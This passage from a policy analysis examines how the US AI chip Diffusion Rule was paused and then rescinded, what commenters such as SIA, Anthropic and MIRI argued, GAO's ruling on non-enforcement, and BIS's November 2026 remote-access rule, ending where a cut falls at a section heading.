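On May 13, two days before compliance was due, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. The delay made this decision much simpler because no exporter had yet had to seek a license under the new restrictions, and BIS had not refused anyone for exceeding a country's cap.

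If compliance had started in January, companies would have spent the spring applying for licenses and competing for space under the caps. Some would have won large allocations, and others would have gone through vetting to become validated end users. Dropping the rule would then have taken away an advantage that some companies had worked to get, and they might have defended the rule. Because of the delay, companies stood to lose mostly the money they had spent preparing.

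People on both sides came to describe the rule as if it had not yet taken effect. WilmerHale's lawyers wrote that it had been "slated to go into effect" on May 15, although it had been in effect since January. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, refers to "the proposed AI Diffusion Rule". Both descriptions are legally wrong, but they match how the four months worked in practice, because the next administration could treat BIS's binding rule almost like a draft.

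The Bureau of Industry and Security removed most of the rule from its regulations in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". A shorter delay would have made the policy more likely to last, but it would also have imposed an untested system on companies with even less warning.

### What the docket contained

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) public docket listed 67 comments on May 17, 2025. This may not be the final count, because agencies can take time to post comments. The number seems low for a rule that covered nearly every country, but one comment can represent many companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association's members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue.

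Not all commenters wanted the rule withdrawn. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated April 29, strongly supports it as a way to compete with China and curb chip smuggling, and asks the administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary released the next day, presents an American lead in computing power as essential to security and prosperity. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule, which would have limited access to chips in countries where some of its competitors are based.

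DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the European technology association, filed a comment on May 9 that expressed concern about a rule announced in the Biden administration's last days and argued that the United States and the EU depend on each other's strengths. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, filed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, begins from the strategic advantage that countries could gain from having the most advanced models and being able to use them widely.

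MIRI's response is dated May 14, the day after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. MIRI gave advice on American export controls in general. It discussed how they might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development, and how officials should update them as algorithms improve and as developers use chips for more than a model's initial training.

Much of the argument took place outside the docket. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes an "increasingly pitched debate" within the executive branch, Congress and industry. A senator's letter or a meeting with the Commerce Secretary could influence the decision without becoming a public comment.

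BIS never answered the comments in a final version of the rule. It sent a related final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS described the rescission as formalizing the decision it had announced in May 2025 and did not mention the comments. BIS then invited new comments for 60 days.

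### Faults that an earlier reader might have caught

SIA's filing is the most useful evidence of what prior comment could have achieved, because it goes through the rule provision by provision. Some of its complaints are about careless drafting, others are about the policy, and a few are overstated.

#### Who counts as the buyer

The exception for small orders let each buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year. BIS called this buyer the "ultimate consignee", a term that elsewhere in the export regulations means the main party abroad that receives the goods. For this exception alone, BIS redefined it as the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the goods. SIA complained that the two meanings would confuse the people who have to apply the rules.

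The confusion could have had serious consequences. If a company has ten subsidiaries that each order 1,700 H100s, the group can receive all 17,000 chips a year without a license under the usual definition, because each subsidiary is a separate buyer. Under the special definition, the parent is the only buyer and the group can receive only 1,700.

BIS probably had a good reason for the special definition, since otherwise a large company could avoid the limit by splitting its order. But it should have used a different term. It also gave a third definition in the preamble, where the ultimate consignee is "the entity that has ownership over the items". A subsidiary can own chips, so that wording would again let a company avoid the limit by splitting its order. BIS could have fixed all of this without changing the limit.

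#### One cap for India and Luxembourg

BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same basic allowance of computing power, and SIA objected that this treated countries as different as India and Luxembourg alike. An allowance of 50,000 H100s would be one for every 13 of Luxembourg's about 670,000 residents, but one for roughly every 28,000 of India's more than 1.4 billion.

BIS was trying to prevent countries outside Tier 1 from training the most advanced models, and a cluster large enough for that is the same size in any country. BIS could therefore defend a uniform cap as a limit on the largest cluster a country could build from ordinary licenses, even though the cap would look absurd as a way to share out chips fairly.

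The defense is incomplete because countries also need chips to run models for their hospitals, businesses and governments, and that need grows with population. BIS could have added an allowance for size or made it easier for large countries to earn a higher cap, but either would have changed the policy, not just corrected the drafting. An Indian company could also have sought approval as a national validated end user, whose chips did not count toward the country's cap.

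SIA also warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, and that companies would apply early and for more chips than they needed to block competitors. BIS had partly anticipated this. It required a purchase order with each application, generally limited the license to the quantity ordered, and normally made the license expire after a year. But the purchase order could be conditional on getting the license, so a company could still reserve space under the cap without much risk.

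#### Limits that did not grow

SIA called the limit on small orders "already outdated". Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the computing power of their products in two years, and they expected future products to double or triple it again. The yearly limit would cover about 1,700 H100s, but only about 425 chips with four times the power.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, since 425 of the newer chips would provide as much computing power as 1,700 H100s. The real complaint is that customers' ordinary needs were growing while the limit stayed the same.

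BIS's treatment of vetted companies supports SIA's argument. It let the allowance for a national validated end user grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but kept the small-order limit at 26.9 million TPP a year. That limit was about 4 percent of a vetted company's allowance at the start and would have been about 0.5 percent by 2027. If 26.9 million TPP was harmless in 2025 because it was far too little to train a leading model, BIS could have kept its aim and still raised the limit as leading models grew.

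There is also an argument for caution because, as MIRI pointed out, better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing power over time. BIS would have had to weigh this against the growing needs of ordinary customers. It promised yearly reviews of the country caps and the allowances for vetted companies, but did not mention one for the small-order limit.

#### Replacement chips

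Glueck and SIA both asked whether replacement chips would count toward the cap, a question BIS had only partly answered. In the preamble, BIS wrote that chips lost to damage, failure or resale would stop counting toward a country's allowance. In the regulation, it repeated this for national validated end users but not in the paragraph on country caps, which covered only how BIS would add up the chips it had licensed.

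It is also unclear how BIS would have known that a chip had failed. Validated end users had to report such losses twice a year, but ordinary license holders had no such duty under the rule. A company replacing 500 broken chips could reasonably have wondered whether the replacements would count as 500 additional chips or none.

#### Wafers and repeated counting

SIA argued that BIS would count the same chips several times while companies were still making them. A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, which a factory cuts into small pieces called dies. The dies may then go to other plants, sometimes in other countries, for testing and packaging. Under the separate foundry rule, BIS presumed that many advanced dies were data center chips, and SIA feared that each move would use up part of a cap.

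Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 dies, each with the computing power of an H100, and BIS counts them at three production steps in one country:

10,000 × 15,800 = 158 million TPP

158 million × 3 = 474 million TPP

474 million ÷ 790 million = 60 percent of the country's cap

The country would have lost more than half of its allowance without building a data center.

SIA's example shows less than this. In an annex to its comments, chips with 0.9 million TPP of real computing power produce a count of 2.7 million, but that is the total for all countries on the production route. If the 10,000 dies went through three countries, with one step in each, each country would lose 158 million TPP, or 20 percent of its cap. One country would lose 60 percent only if BIS had licensed three separate movements into or within it.

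In most cases BIS would not have counted these chips. Most private manufacturers could use the supply-chain exception, and BIS wrote in the preamble that shipments under it "do not count toward country caps". The regulation leads to the same result, because BIS would have counted only licensed chips. SIA criticized the exception elsewhere in its filing but did not explain why ordinary manufacturing would fall outside it.

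Manufacturers controlled by a foreign government could not use the exception, nor could companies repairing finished chips. If these companies needed licenses, their chips might have counted more than once. SIA also pointed out that a packaging plant might be unable to calculate a die's TPP, because the foundry rule prevented it from relying on the specifications of designers that BIS had not approved. That would have made a license application very hard to complete. But SIA's general claim, that countries with chip factories would exceed their caps because of the volume of wafers moving through them, is probably wrong for most private manufacturers.

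Companies might not have found this problem by commenting on the diffusion rule alone, because they would have needed to read it alongside the foundry rule, which BIS published a day later.

#### Smaller faults

SIA raised several other points that BIS could have settled without abandoning its policy.

| Subject | What SIA objected to | A possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | The supply-chain exception covered making and storing chips, but not repairing or refurbishing them | Add repairs to the exception |
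| Distributors | A seller could not use the small-order exception through a distributor, even if it knew the final customer | Allow these sales if the seller identifies the customer |
| Headquarters | A buyer's tier depended on where it was "headquartered", but the term needed a definition | Define it, and let companies ask BIS to confirm their status |
| Internal records | Related companies had to keep accounts of chips they passed to each other under the supply-chain exception | Exempt transfers within a corporate group |

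SIA described its list as incomplete, and the list omitted what may be the rule's most important inconsistency. In the section on national validated end users, BIS wrote that assurances between governments "may be sought" before it approved a company. In the guidelines at the end of the same rule, BIS made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. A Tier 2 company therefore could not tell whether it needed such an arrangement to qualify for up to 320,000 H100s.

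BIS also gave universal validated end users two different notice periods for data centers in new countries. One provision required them to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center, and another required 60 days' notice of planned construction in a country they had not previously named. BIS may have wanted two separate notices, but it did not explain how the two requirements related to each other.

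The rule also contains editing mistakes. BIS once called the small-order exception "License Exception TPP" instead of LPP, and in the Tier 1 exception it referred to a paragraph (b)(4) that does not exist. Together with the conflicting provisions, these mistakes give some support to the critics who called the rule rushed, though any long regulation may contain a few.

### Disagreement with the caps themselves

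SIA also had objections that clearer definitions would not have resolved. It argued that a "country-by-country quota system" would lead foreign customers to choose other suppliers, even if their technology was less advanced and less secure. It said it was unclear whether BIS had the resources to implement and enforce the rule. SIA also wanted BIS to check, before restricting American chips, whether foreign companies could supply comparable ones in sufficient quantity.

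SIA presented some policy demands as simplifications. For example, it asked BIS to replace the new tiers with country groups already in the export regulations, which companies knew how to use. That would have made compliance easier, but BIS could not have agreed to it as a technical correction, because it would also have let more countries into the top group, including some of the NATO allies that BIS had put in Tier 2.

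SIA also objected that the rule covered consumer products such as gaming chips. The rule required a license for some of them, but BIS had extended an existing exception to cover chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers. A company could therefore have kept selling powerful gaming chips in Tier 2 countries without a license, as long as the buyer was not from a Tier 3 country. SIA's request that BIS simplify the exception was reasonable, but gaming companies would not have had to compete with data centers for space under the caps.

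## How the rule was withdrawn and replaced without prior notice

Comments on the diffusion rule were due on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS replaced the rule in November 2026 without proposing the replacement first. Most of the procedural complaints made in January 2025 would also apply to one or both of these decisions.

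### The May 2025 press release

Commerce told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department also promised to rescind the rule through a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement "in the future". The notice appeared 18 months later.

Commerce published two versions of the press release. In the PDF, dated May 12, it wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page, dated May 13, that it had "announced" one. Neither version changed the regulation. Commerce later told GAO that it had meant to start a rulemaking, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete.

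BIS also warned companies that day that using Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, could violate US export controls and lead to heavy penalties, including prison. Companies learned from one set of announcements that they could ignore a published regulation and that chips they might already own could expose them to penalties.

Commerce could have removed or suspended the rule by publishing a short notice that took effect at once, rather than proceeding by press release, because the exemption in section 1762 covers repeals as well as new controls. Six months later, in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) used such a notice to stay for one year its interim final rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The stay and its end date appeared in the regulations.

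Commerce may have had a practical reason not to repeal the diffusion rule immediately. The rule had rearranged older chip controls as well as adding new ones, so deleting it would have removed some controls that the administration wanted to keep. Staying only the country caps, the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights would have avoided this problem, but BIS would have had to work out which provisions to suspend.

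### What exporters had to guess

For 18 months, the regulations required licenses that BIS did not expect anyone to request. A company could, for example, ship advanced chips to Poland without a license, as it had before the diffusion rule, but its only protection against enforcement was the press release, which Commerce could have withdrawn as easily as it had issued it.

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In the diffusion rule, BIS moved this requirement from one part of the export regulations to another. When Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it was unclear whether the older license requirement still applied.

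Exporters asked BIS whether the 2023 requirement still applied, Holland & Knight (2026) report. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the "rollback" of the diffusion rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig drew the same conclusion in its client alert, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

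A distributor might have sold chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia in the summer of 2025, believing that BIS's announcement about the diffusion rule, which was aimed at other countries, had also ended enforcement of the 2023 license requirement. By BIS's later account, that sale needed a license all along, so the distributor would have violated one of the controls most directly aimed at China. If BIS had published an amendment to the regulations in May 2025, its lawyers would have had to decide where the 2023 requirement now belonged, and exporters could have read the result.

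The parts of the diffusion rule that helped exporters were similarly in doubt. BIS had let companies use the new license exceptions from January 2025, and GAO later counted those exceptions among the provisions Commerce had set aside. Yet BIS eventually kept one of them, for chips in the supply chain. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly those that wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

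### The Government Accountability Office decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce's announced rescission was a rule that had to go to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December, received them on January 30, 2026, and issued its decision, B-337935, on May 12.

GAO treated the press release as two separate actions, one of which was the planned rescission. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a process, and GAO agreed. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, so there was no final repeal for Congress to review.

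The other action, the instruction not to enforce the rule, had taken effect immediately. The CRA uses the APA's broad definition of a rule, which covers an agency statement that applies in the future and is meant to carry out, interpret or set law or policy, or to describe the agency's procedures. GAO found that the instruction met this definition because it came from a federal agency, applied to everyone subject to the diffusion rule, concerned future enforcement, and changed the government's policy.

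GAO then found that none of the CRA's three exceptions applied. The instruction was not aimed at a particular company, and it was not about personnel or internal management. The third exception, for agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, was more plausible because Commerce had addressed the instruction to its own staff. But GAO decided that the instruction substantially affected outsiders, since Commerce had in practice suspended the rule's license and reporting requirements.

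Commerce had two main arguments against this conclusion. The first, which relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, was that the press release was not a final agency action. Under that decision's test, an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. It also thought the instruction was final in the ordinary sense. In 2024, GAO had found that another agency's draft guidance was not a rule, because the agency was asking for comments and planned to revise the draft. Commerce had not asked for comments on the instruction or described any later stage at which it might reconsider. The lack of procedure therefore counted against Commerce, which could not call its decision preliminary.

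Commerce also argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier decisions in which GAO had found that such policies did not have to go to Congress. One, from 2018, concerned a Justice Department memorandum that told prosecutors to adopt "zero tolerance" toward people who entered the country illegally. GAO distinguished that case because the memorandum had not changed people's legal obligations. GAO found a closer match in its January 2026 decision about the credit union regulator, which had used a press statement to drop a requirement that some credit unions report their overdraft fee income.

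Commerce's comparison is somewhat persuasive. The text of the diffusion rule had not changed either, and GAO insisted that the rule was still legally in effect, so exporters formally had the same obligations on May 14 as on May 12. But the Justice Department had decided how vigorously to enforce a law, whereas Commerce had decided not to enforce a whole regulation against anybody. Commerce also weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal instruction would not have.

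The decision did not reinstate the rule. GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule, and the CRA bars courts from reviewing an agency's failure to comply. Congress could have tried to cancel the non-enforcement policy through a fast-track resolution, but President Trump was unlikely to sign one.

The diffusion rule was still law, and according to GAO, the government should have sent Congress its policy of not enforcing the rule before that policy took effect. Yet exporters had little reason to expect a penalty for following the government's announcement. Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

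### The draft that BIS withdrew

BIS prepared a replacement while GAO was considering Warren's request. On February 26, 2026, the White House's regulatory review office received a BIS rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). It belonged to the same rulemaking as the diffusion rule, under a new name. BIS withdrew it from review in March.

BIS had described its plans only briefly, in the spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations. It wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The word "portions" was an early hint that some of the rule would survive.

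BIS submitted the draft as a final rule, so it apparently meant to make the replacement binding without publishing a proposal. It could have cited the 2025 comments as its consultation and answered them in the final rule. That would have been better than no consultation, but the commenters had been writing about the Biden administration's tiers and caps and could not have discussed a new framework that BIS had described in one sentence.

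In its May decision, GAO wrote that it was not aware of any steps to rescind and replace the rule. It was relying on a January letter from Commerce, written before BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House. BIS had already withdrawn that draft by the time GAO issued its decision.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS filed the eventual replacement for public inspection on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

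The new rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception for manufacturing chips and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, which are both relevant to why the rest of the diffusion rule failed. It also restored the license requirements that had applied to certain groups of countries before 2025.

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS described these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter files monthly reports. The diffusion rule would also have required licenses for all five countries because they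 were in Tier 2.

Another new control concerns remote access. A company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data center abroad. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. In H100s, the threshold is:

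12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is less than half of what a single buyer in a Tier 2 country could have received each year under the diffusion rule's exception for small orders. It applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and linked data centers count together. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

This control changed a position that BIS had held for 17 years. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data center companies had been free to build businesses on that advice. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of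 past arrangements with Chinese customers, so some companies had to reconsider those arrangements as well as their future plans.

BIS gave data centers already serving such customers above the threshold 90 days to obtain a license, until February 17, 2027. Comments close about four weeks before that deadline, which gives BIS some time to correct mistakes. This is a modest improvement on the diffusion rule, whose comment deadline and main compliance date were the same day. Exporters whose chips were already on the way can use a separate 30-day saving clause. Most of the other new requirements applied immediately.

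| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Press release, May 2025 | Replacement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proposal | No | No | No |
| Time between official text and legal effect | A weekend, at most | None | Three days |
| Time to comply with new restrictions | 120 days for most | Not applicable | None for most, 90 days for some data centers |
| Comments afterwards | 120 days | None on the decision itself | 60 days |
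| Time left in the president's term | One week | Three years and eight months | Two years and two months |

The replacement was not a complete surprise. Wiley's lawyers called it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster wrote that people had generally expected some of its provisions but not others. BIS had also taken comments in 2024 on its proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. But that proposal was about checking and reporting on customers, so the operator of a data center in Malaysia would not have learned from it that they might soon need a license.

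The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule's text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the President's staff for security policy), which had also ordered it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

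Other departments routinely help shape export controls, but an agency seldom announces that somebody else wrote one. Whatever its legal status, this arrangement makes consultation harder. Companies that had been talking to BIS may have been talking to the wrong officials, and their comments will now go to an agency that says it did not write the text.

### Who objected in November 2026

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule without reservation, calling it an important step in keeping chips out of the wrong hands. His statement on the day of the announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), did not mention the procedure. His response was consistent with his position in January 2025, when he had urged the Biden administration to act before it left office.

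Singapore's government made no procedural complaint either. Two ministries said on November 17 that they were studying the rule and had been in contact with American officials about its scope (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that day, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

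Prime Minister Lawrence Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on its trade. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using their chips.

Malaysia's response was closer to the complaints Poland had made in 2025. Two days after the announcement, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani was still asking the US embassy and American trade officials for details of the license requirements and the limits on serving other companies. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once the US government had officially told him what the rule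 required. By the time the rule took effect the next day, there were also calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance to companies, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

On December 1, Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Consultation could have revealed this sort of problem. Washington wanted Malaysia's help to stop chips from reaching China but had not first made sure that Malaysia had the information it would need.

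Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's objections were about substance. He told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies make there be exported only to the United States, but would reject the same condition for Chinese and other foreign companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar had raised Malaysia's position with Trump at a recent summit in Manila. The condition he described does not match the November rule, which restricts chip exports to Malaysia, so he may have been referring to a different part of the talks with Washington.

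Neither Wong nor Anwar was reported to have complained about a lack of warning. They had less reason than Poland to feel slighted. BIS had put Poland, a NATO ally, in Tier 2, below allies such as Germany. In Southeast Asia, American officials had been worried about smuggling for some time. In June 2025, BIS had inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of rerouting Nvidia chips to China. Both leaders were also still negotiating access to chips, and a public argument about procedure might not have helped them.

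It is too early to judge industry's response. Companies and trade associations have until January 19 to file comments, and Morrison Foerster advised affected companies to consider doing so.

### Inconsistency, law or circumstance

A critic who demanded notice in January 2025 but was content with the press release in May could be accused of inconsistency. A partial defense is that companies need warning of a new restriction so that they can change contracts and shipments, but can usually adapt to its removal at little cost. A comment period would also have delayed the relief they wanted.

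But preparation time was not the only reason to give notice. Several critics had argued that officials make better rules when they hear from the people affected, and this applies to repeals too, which the APA defines as rulemaking. Anthropic had asked the administration to strengthen the diffusion rule, and it had as good a claim to an answer as the companies that wanted the rule withdrawn. A comment period on the repeal might also have revealed the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries a year before BIS cleared it up.

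Warren's request to GAO shows that procedural objections can come from either side. She had agreed that the diffusion rule was too complicated, but she challenged the way a Republican administration had set it aside. Her challenge concerned Congress's right to review the decision, not public comment. The November rule will be a better test of whether the trade associations are sincere about procedure, because it imposes restrictions instead of removing them. SIA and ITI both asked the Biden administration for a proposed rule, so if they are sincere they should also object to this interim final rule, even if they prefer its contents.

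The two administrations acted alike mostly because of the law. Congress let BIS make binding export controls before hearing from the public, and officials of both parties have found this convenient. Proposing a rule first takes time, invites lobbying and lets buyers act before the limits apply. An agency that can lawfully avoid these drawbacks will usually do so, unless its leaders see enough value in public comments.

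The officials who issued the November rule should have more than two years to read the comments, correct the rule and answer for the results, so the objection to issuing a rule in an administration's last week does not apply. They also had a better argument for giving no notice than those who issued the diffusion rule. The November rule was aimed at Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and a long public debate would have given those companies time to rent more computing power and train models with it. That argument is weaker for ordinary buyers in Brazil or Thailand, and the 90 days for existing data centers weaken it further.

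The November rule added license requirements for five countries, whereas the diffusion rule would have required a license or an exception for shipments to almost every country. The lack of prior comment on the November rule is therefore less serious, although its remote-access control reaches data centers everywhere. However, the Trump administration gave most of the exporters affected by the November rule only three days' warning, while the Biden administration had given companies four months before most of the diffusion rule's restrictions applied.

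## Whether wider consultation would have saved the rule

Wider consultation probably would not have saved the tiers or the country caps, because the Trump administration disagreed with the policy behind them. It might have saved a simpler system of worldwide licensing, but only if BIS had started well before the 2024 election.

### What would have had to be different

Suppose BIS had published the whole text as a proposed rule, taken comments for a month or two, and answered them in a final rule before Biden left office. Suppose also that American diplomats had confidentially discussed the Tier 1 tests with the governments that were going to fail them. That would have been much more consultation than the private meetings Biden officials described. In January 2025, SIA and ITI instead requested a proposed rule that the next administration would have had to finish.

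"Saving the rule" could mean that BIS would still be enforcing the tiers and country caps in late 2026, or, more loosely, that it would be requiring licenses for advanced chips in most of the world, perhaps with different limits or none. Counting the survival of any part of the rule would be pointless, because BIS kept the supply-chain exception and its worldwide reach over foreign-made chips without formally consulting anyone.

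Comments might also have persuaded the Biden administration itself to drop the caps. The resulting rule might well have lasted, but without the policy its critics most disliked.

### Counting back from January 2025

Two rules from the same period give an idea of how long consultation takes. The first is the Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, which bans some American investments in Chinese companies working on sensitive technologies and requires investors to report others. Treasury published an advance notice on August 14, 2023, asking the public questions before it had a draft. It published the draft, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), on July 5, 2024, and took comments until August 4. It published the final rule on November 15, 2024, according to *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), a summary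 by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The process took 459 days, or 15 months, including 133 days from proposal to final rule.

The second is BIS's own connected vehicles rule, which restricts technology from foreign adversaries in cars that communicate with outside networks. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), BIS published an advance notice on March 1, 2024, a proposal on September 26 and the final rule on January 16, 2025. The final rule came 321 days after the advance notice, 112 days after the proposal and one day after the diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register.

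The table applies those two speeds to the diffusion rule to find the latest dates on which BIS could have started. Its two finishing dates are January 15, 2025, when BIS published the rule, and September 22, 2024, which is 120 days before the inauguration. If BIS had published a final rule by the September date, with the same delay before compliance, companies would have had to comply by the time Trump took office.

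| Final rule published by | At the speed of | Advance notice needed by | Proposal needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | Outbound investment rule | Mid-October 2023 | Early September 2024 |
| January 15, 2025 | Connected vehicles rule | End of February 2024 | Late September 2024 |
| September 22, 2024 | Outbound investment rule | Late June 2023 | Mid-May 2024 |
| September 22, 2024 | Connected vehicles rule | Early November 2023 | Early June 2024 |

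Sullivan's account is that agencies started work on the diffusion rule around May 2024. All four dates for an advance notice had passed by then. If BIS had published one in mid-May, it would have finished the rule at the end of March 2025 at the pace of the vehicles rule, or in mid-August at Treasury's pace. In either case, Trump's appointees would have made the decision.

BIS could have skipped the advance notice, though, and gone straight to a proposal in September. Officials spent eight months writing the rule in private. They could have spent about four months on a draft and four on comments and revisions, and still released the final rule in the same week. The draft would have been rougher, which is acceptable in a proposal.

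That schedule is tight. Treasury's comment period ended 30 days after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, and a 60-day period would have required a diffusion proposal by early August. The diffusion rule's drafters also had to rank nearly every government in the world, which Treasury and the officials who wrote the vehicles rule did not. The proposal would have come out during the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when companies and foreign governments could have lobbied both candidates about it.

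The agencies could have consulted widely on the rule and still published it in January, though with difficulty. For it to be in operation by the inauguration, they would have had to publish a proposal at about the time they started writing the rule.

### What BIS could have gained

The most certain gain from wider consultation is a better-drafted rule. BIS could have corrected most of the drafting faults that SIA found, such as the three definitions of the buyer, without changing its policy. That would have made the rule somewhat easier to follow. But clearer definitions would not have removed the main burden, which was having to apply for licenses, obtain certificates or pass vetting to sell chips to friendly countries.

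It is less clear that wider consultation would have left BIS with fewer opponents. The trade associations would have lost one of their complaints, but they also opposed the caps, and a formal proposal would have given them months to organize. But supporters such as Anthropic could have put their case on the public record before BIS decided, and smaller cloud companies might have won better terms and objected less. Nvidia would probably still have opposed the rule, given how much of its business was abroad.

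Allied support would have been harder to get than the complaints about consultation suggest. Before the rule, most American allies could buy as many advanced chips as they liked without a license. At best, negotiations could have moved a country such as Poland to Tier 1, which would have restored roughly the access it already had. A government that gave security assurances could have doubled its country cap, but it would have had no cap at all if the next administration withdrew the rule. Early talks could have reduced European anger about the tiers, but would not have given many governments a reason to defend the rule.

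Companies that had already passed BIS's vetting might have defended the system, but BIS would have had to start approving them before Trump took office. Each month spent on comments would have delayed the first approvals by a month, unless BIS had also started earlier or shortened the 120 days.

### How a proposal could have failed

A proposed rule binds nobody, so the Trump administration could have ended an unfinished one by not finalizing it. Trump's regulatory freeze of January 20 made this even easier. Drafts can take a long time even under the administration that wrote them; BIS's proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers was still unfinished after almost a year.

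The interim final rule at least forced a decision by May 15, and it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 22 months. When BIS removed most of it, officials had to review the text and decide what to keep, and they kept two useful parts. If they had inherited only a proposal, they could still have put those parts in a new rule, but they would have had to do so deliberately.

Issuing the rule as a proposal, as SIA and ITI asked in January 2025, might have helped it survive. New officials may find it easier to adapt a predecessor's draft than to enforce a predecessor's rule, because they can change the draft and present the result as their own. Commerce could have spent the spring revising the proposal. But it could have revised the interim final rule just as easily and chose not to, so it does not seem to have been looking for a draft to adapt.

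### How other rules fared

Four other rules from about the same time help to test the idea that consultation makes a rule last.

| Rule | Proposed first? | Final or interim final rule published | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment | Yes | November 15, 2024 | In effect since January 2025, and Congress put much of it into law that December |
| Connected vehicles | Yes | January 16, 2025 | Due to take effect on March 17, 2025 |
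| Foundry due diligence | No | January 16, 2025 | Kept, with a deadline extended in April 2026 and stricter terms in November |
| Affiliates | No | September 30, 2025 | Suspended from November 10, 2025, currently until January 10, 2027 |
| AI diffusion | No | January 15, 2025 | Not enforced, and mostly rescinded in November 2026 |

#### The outbound investment rule

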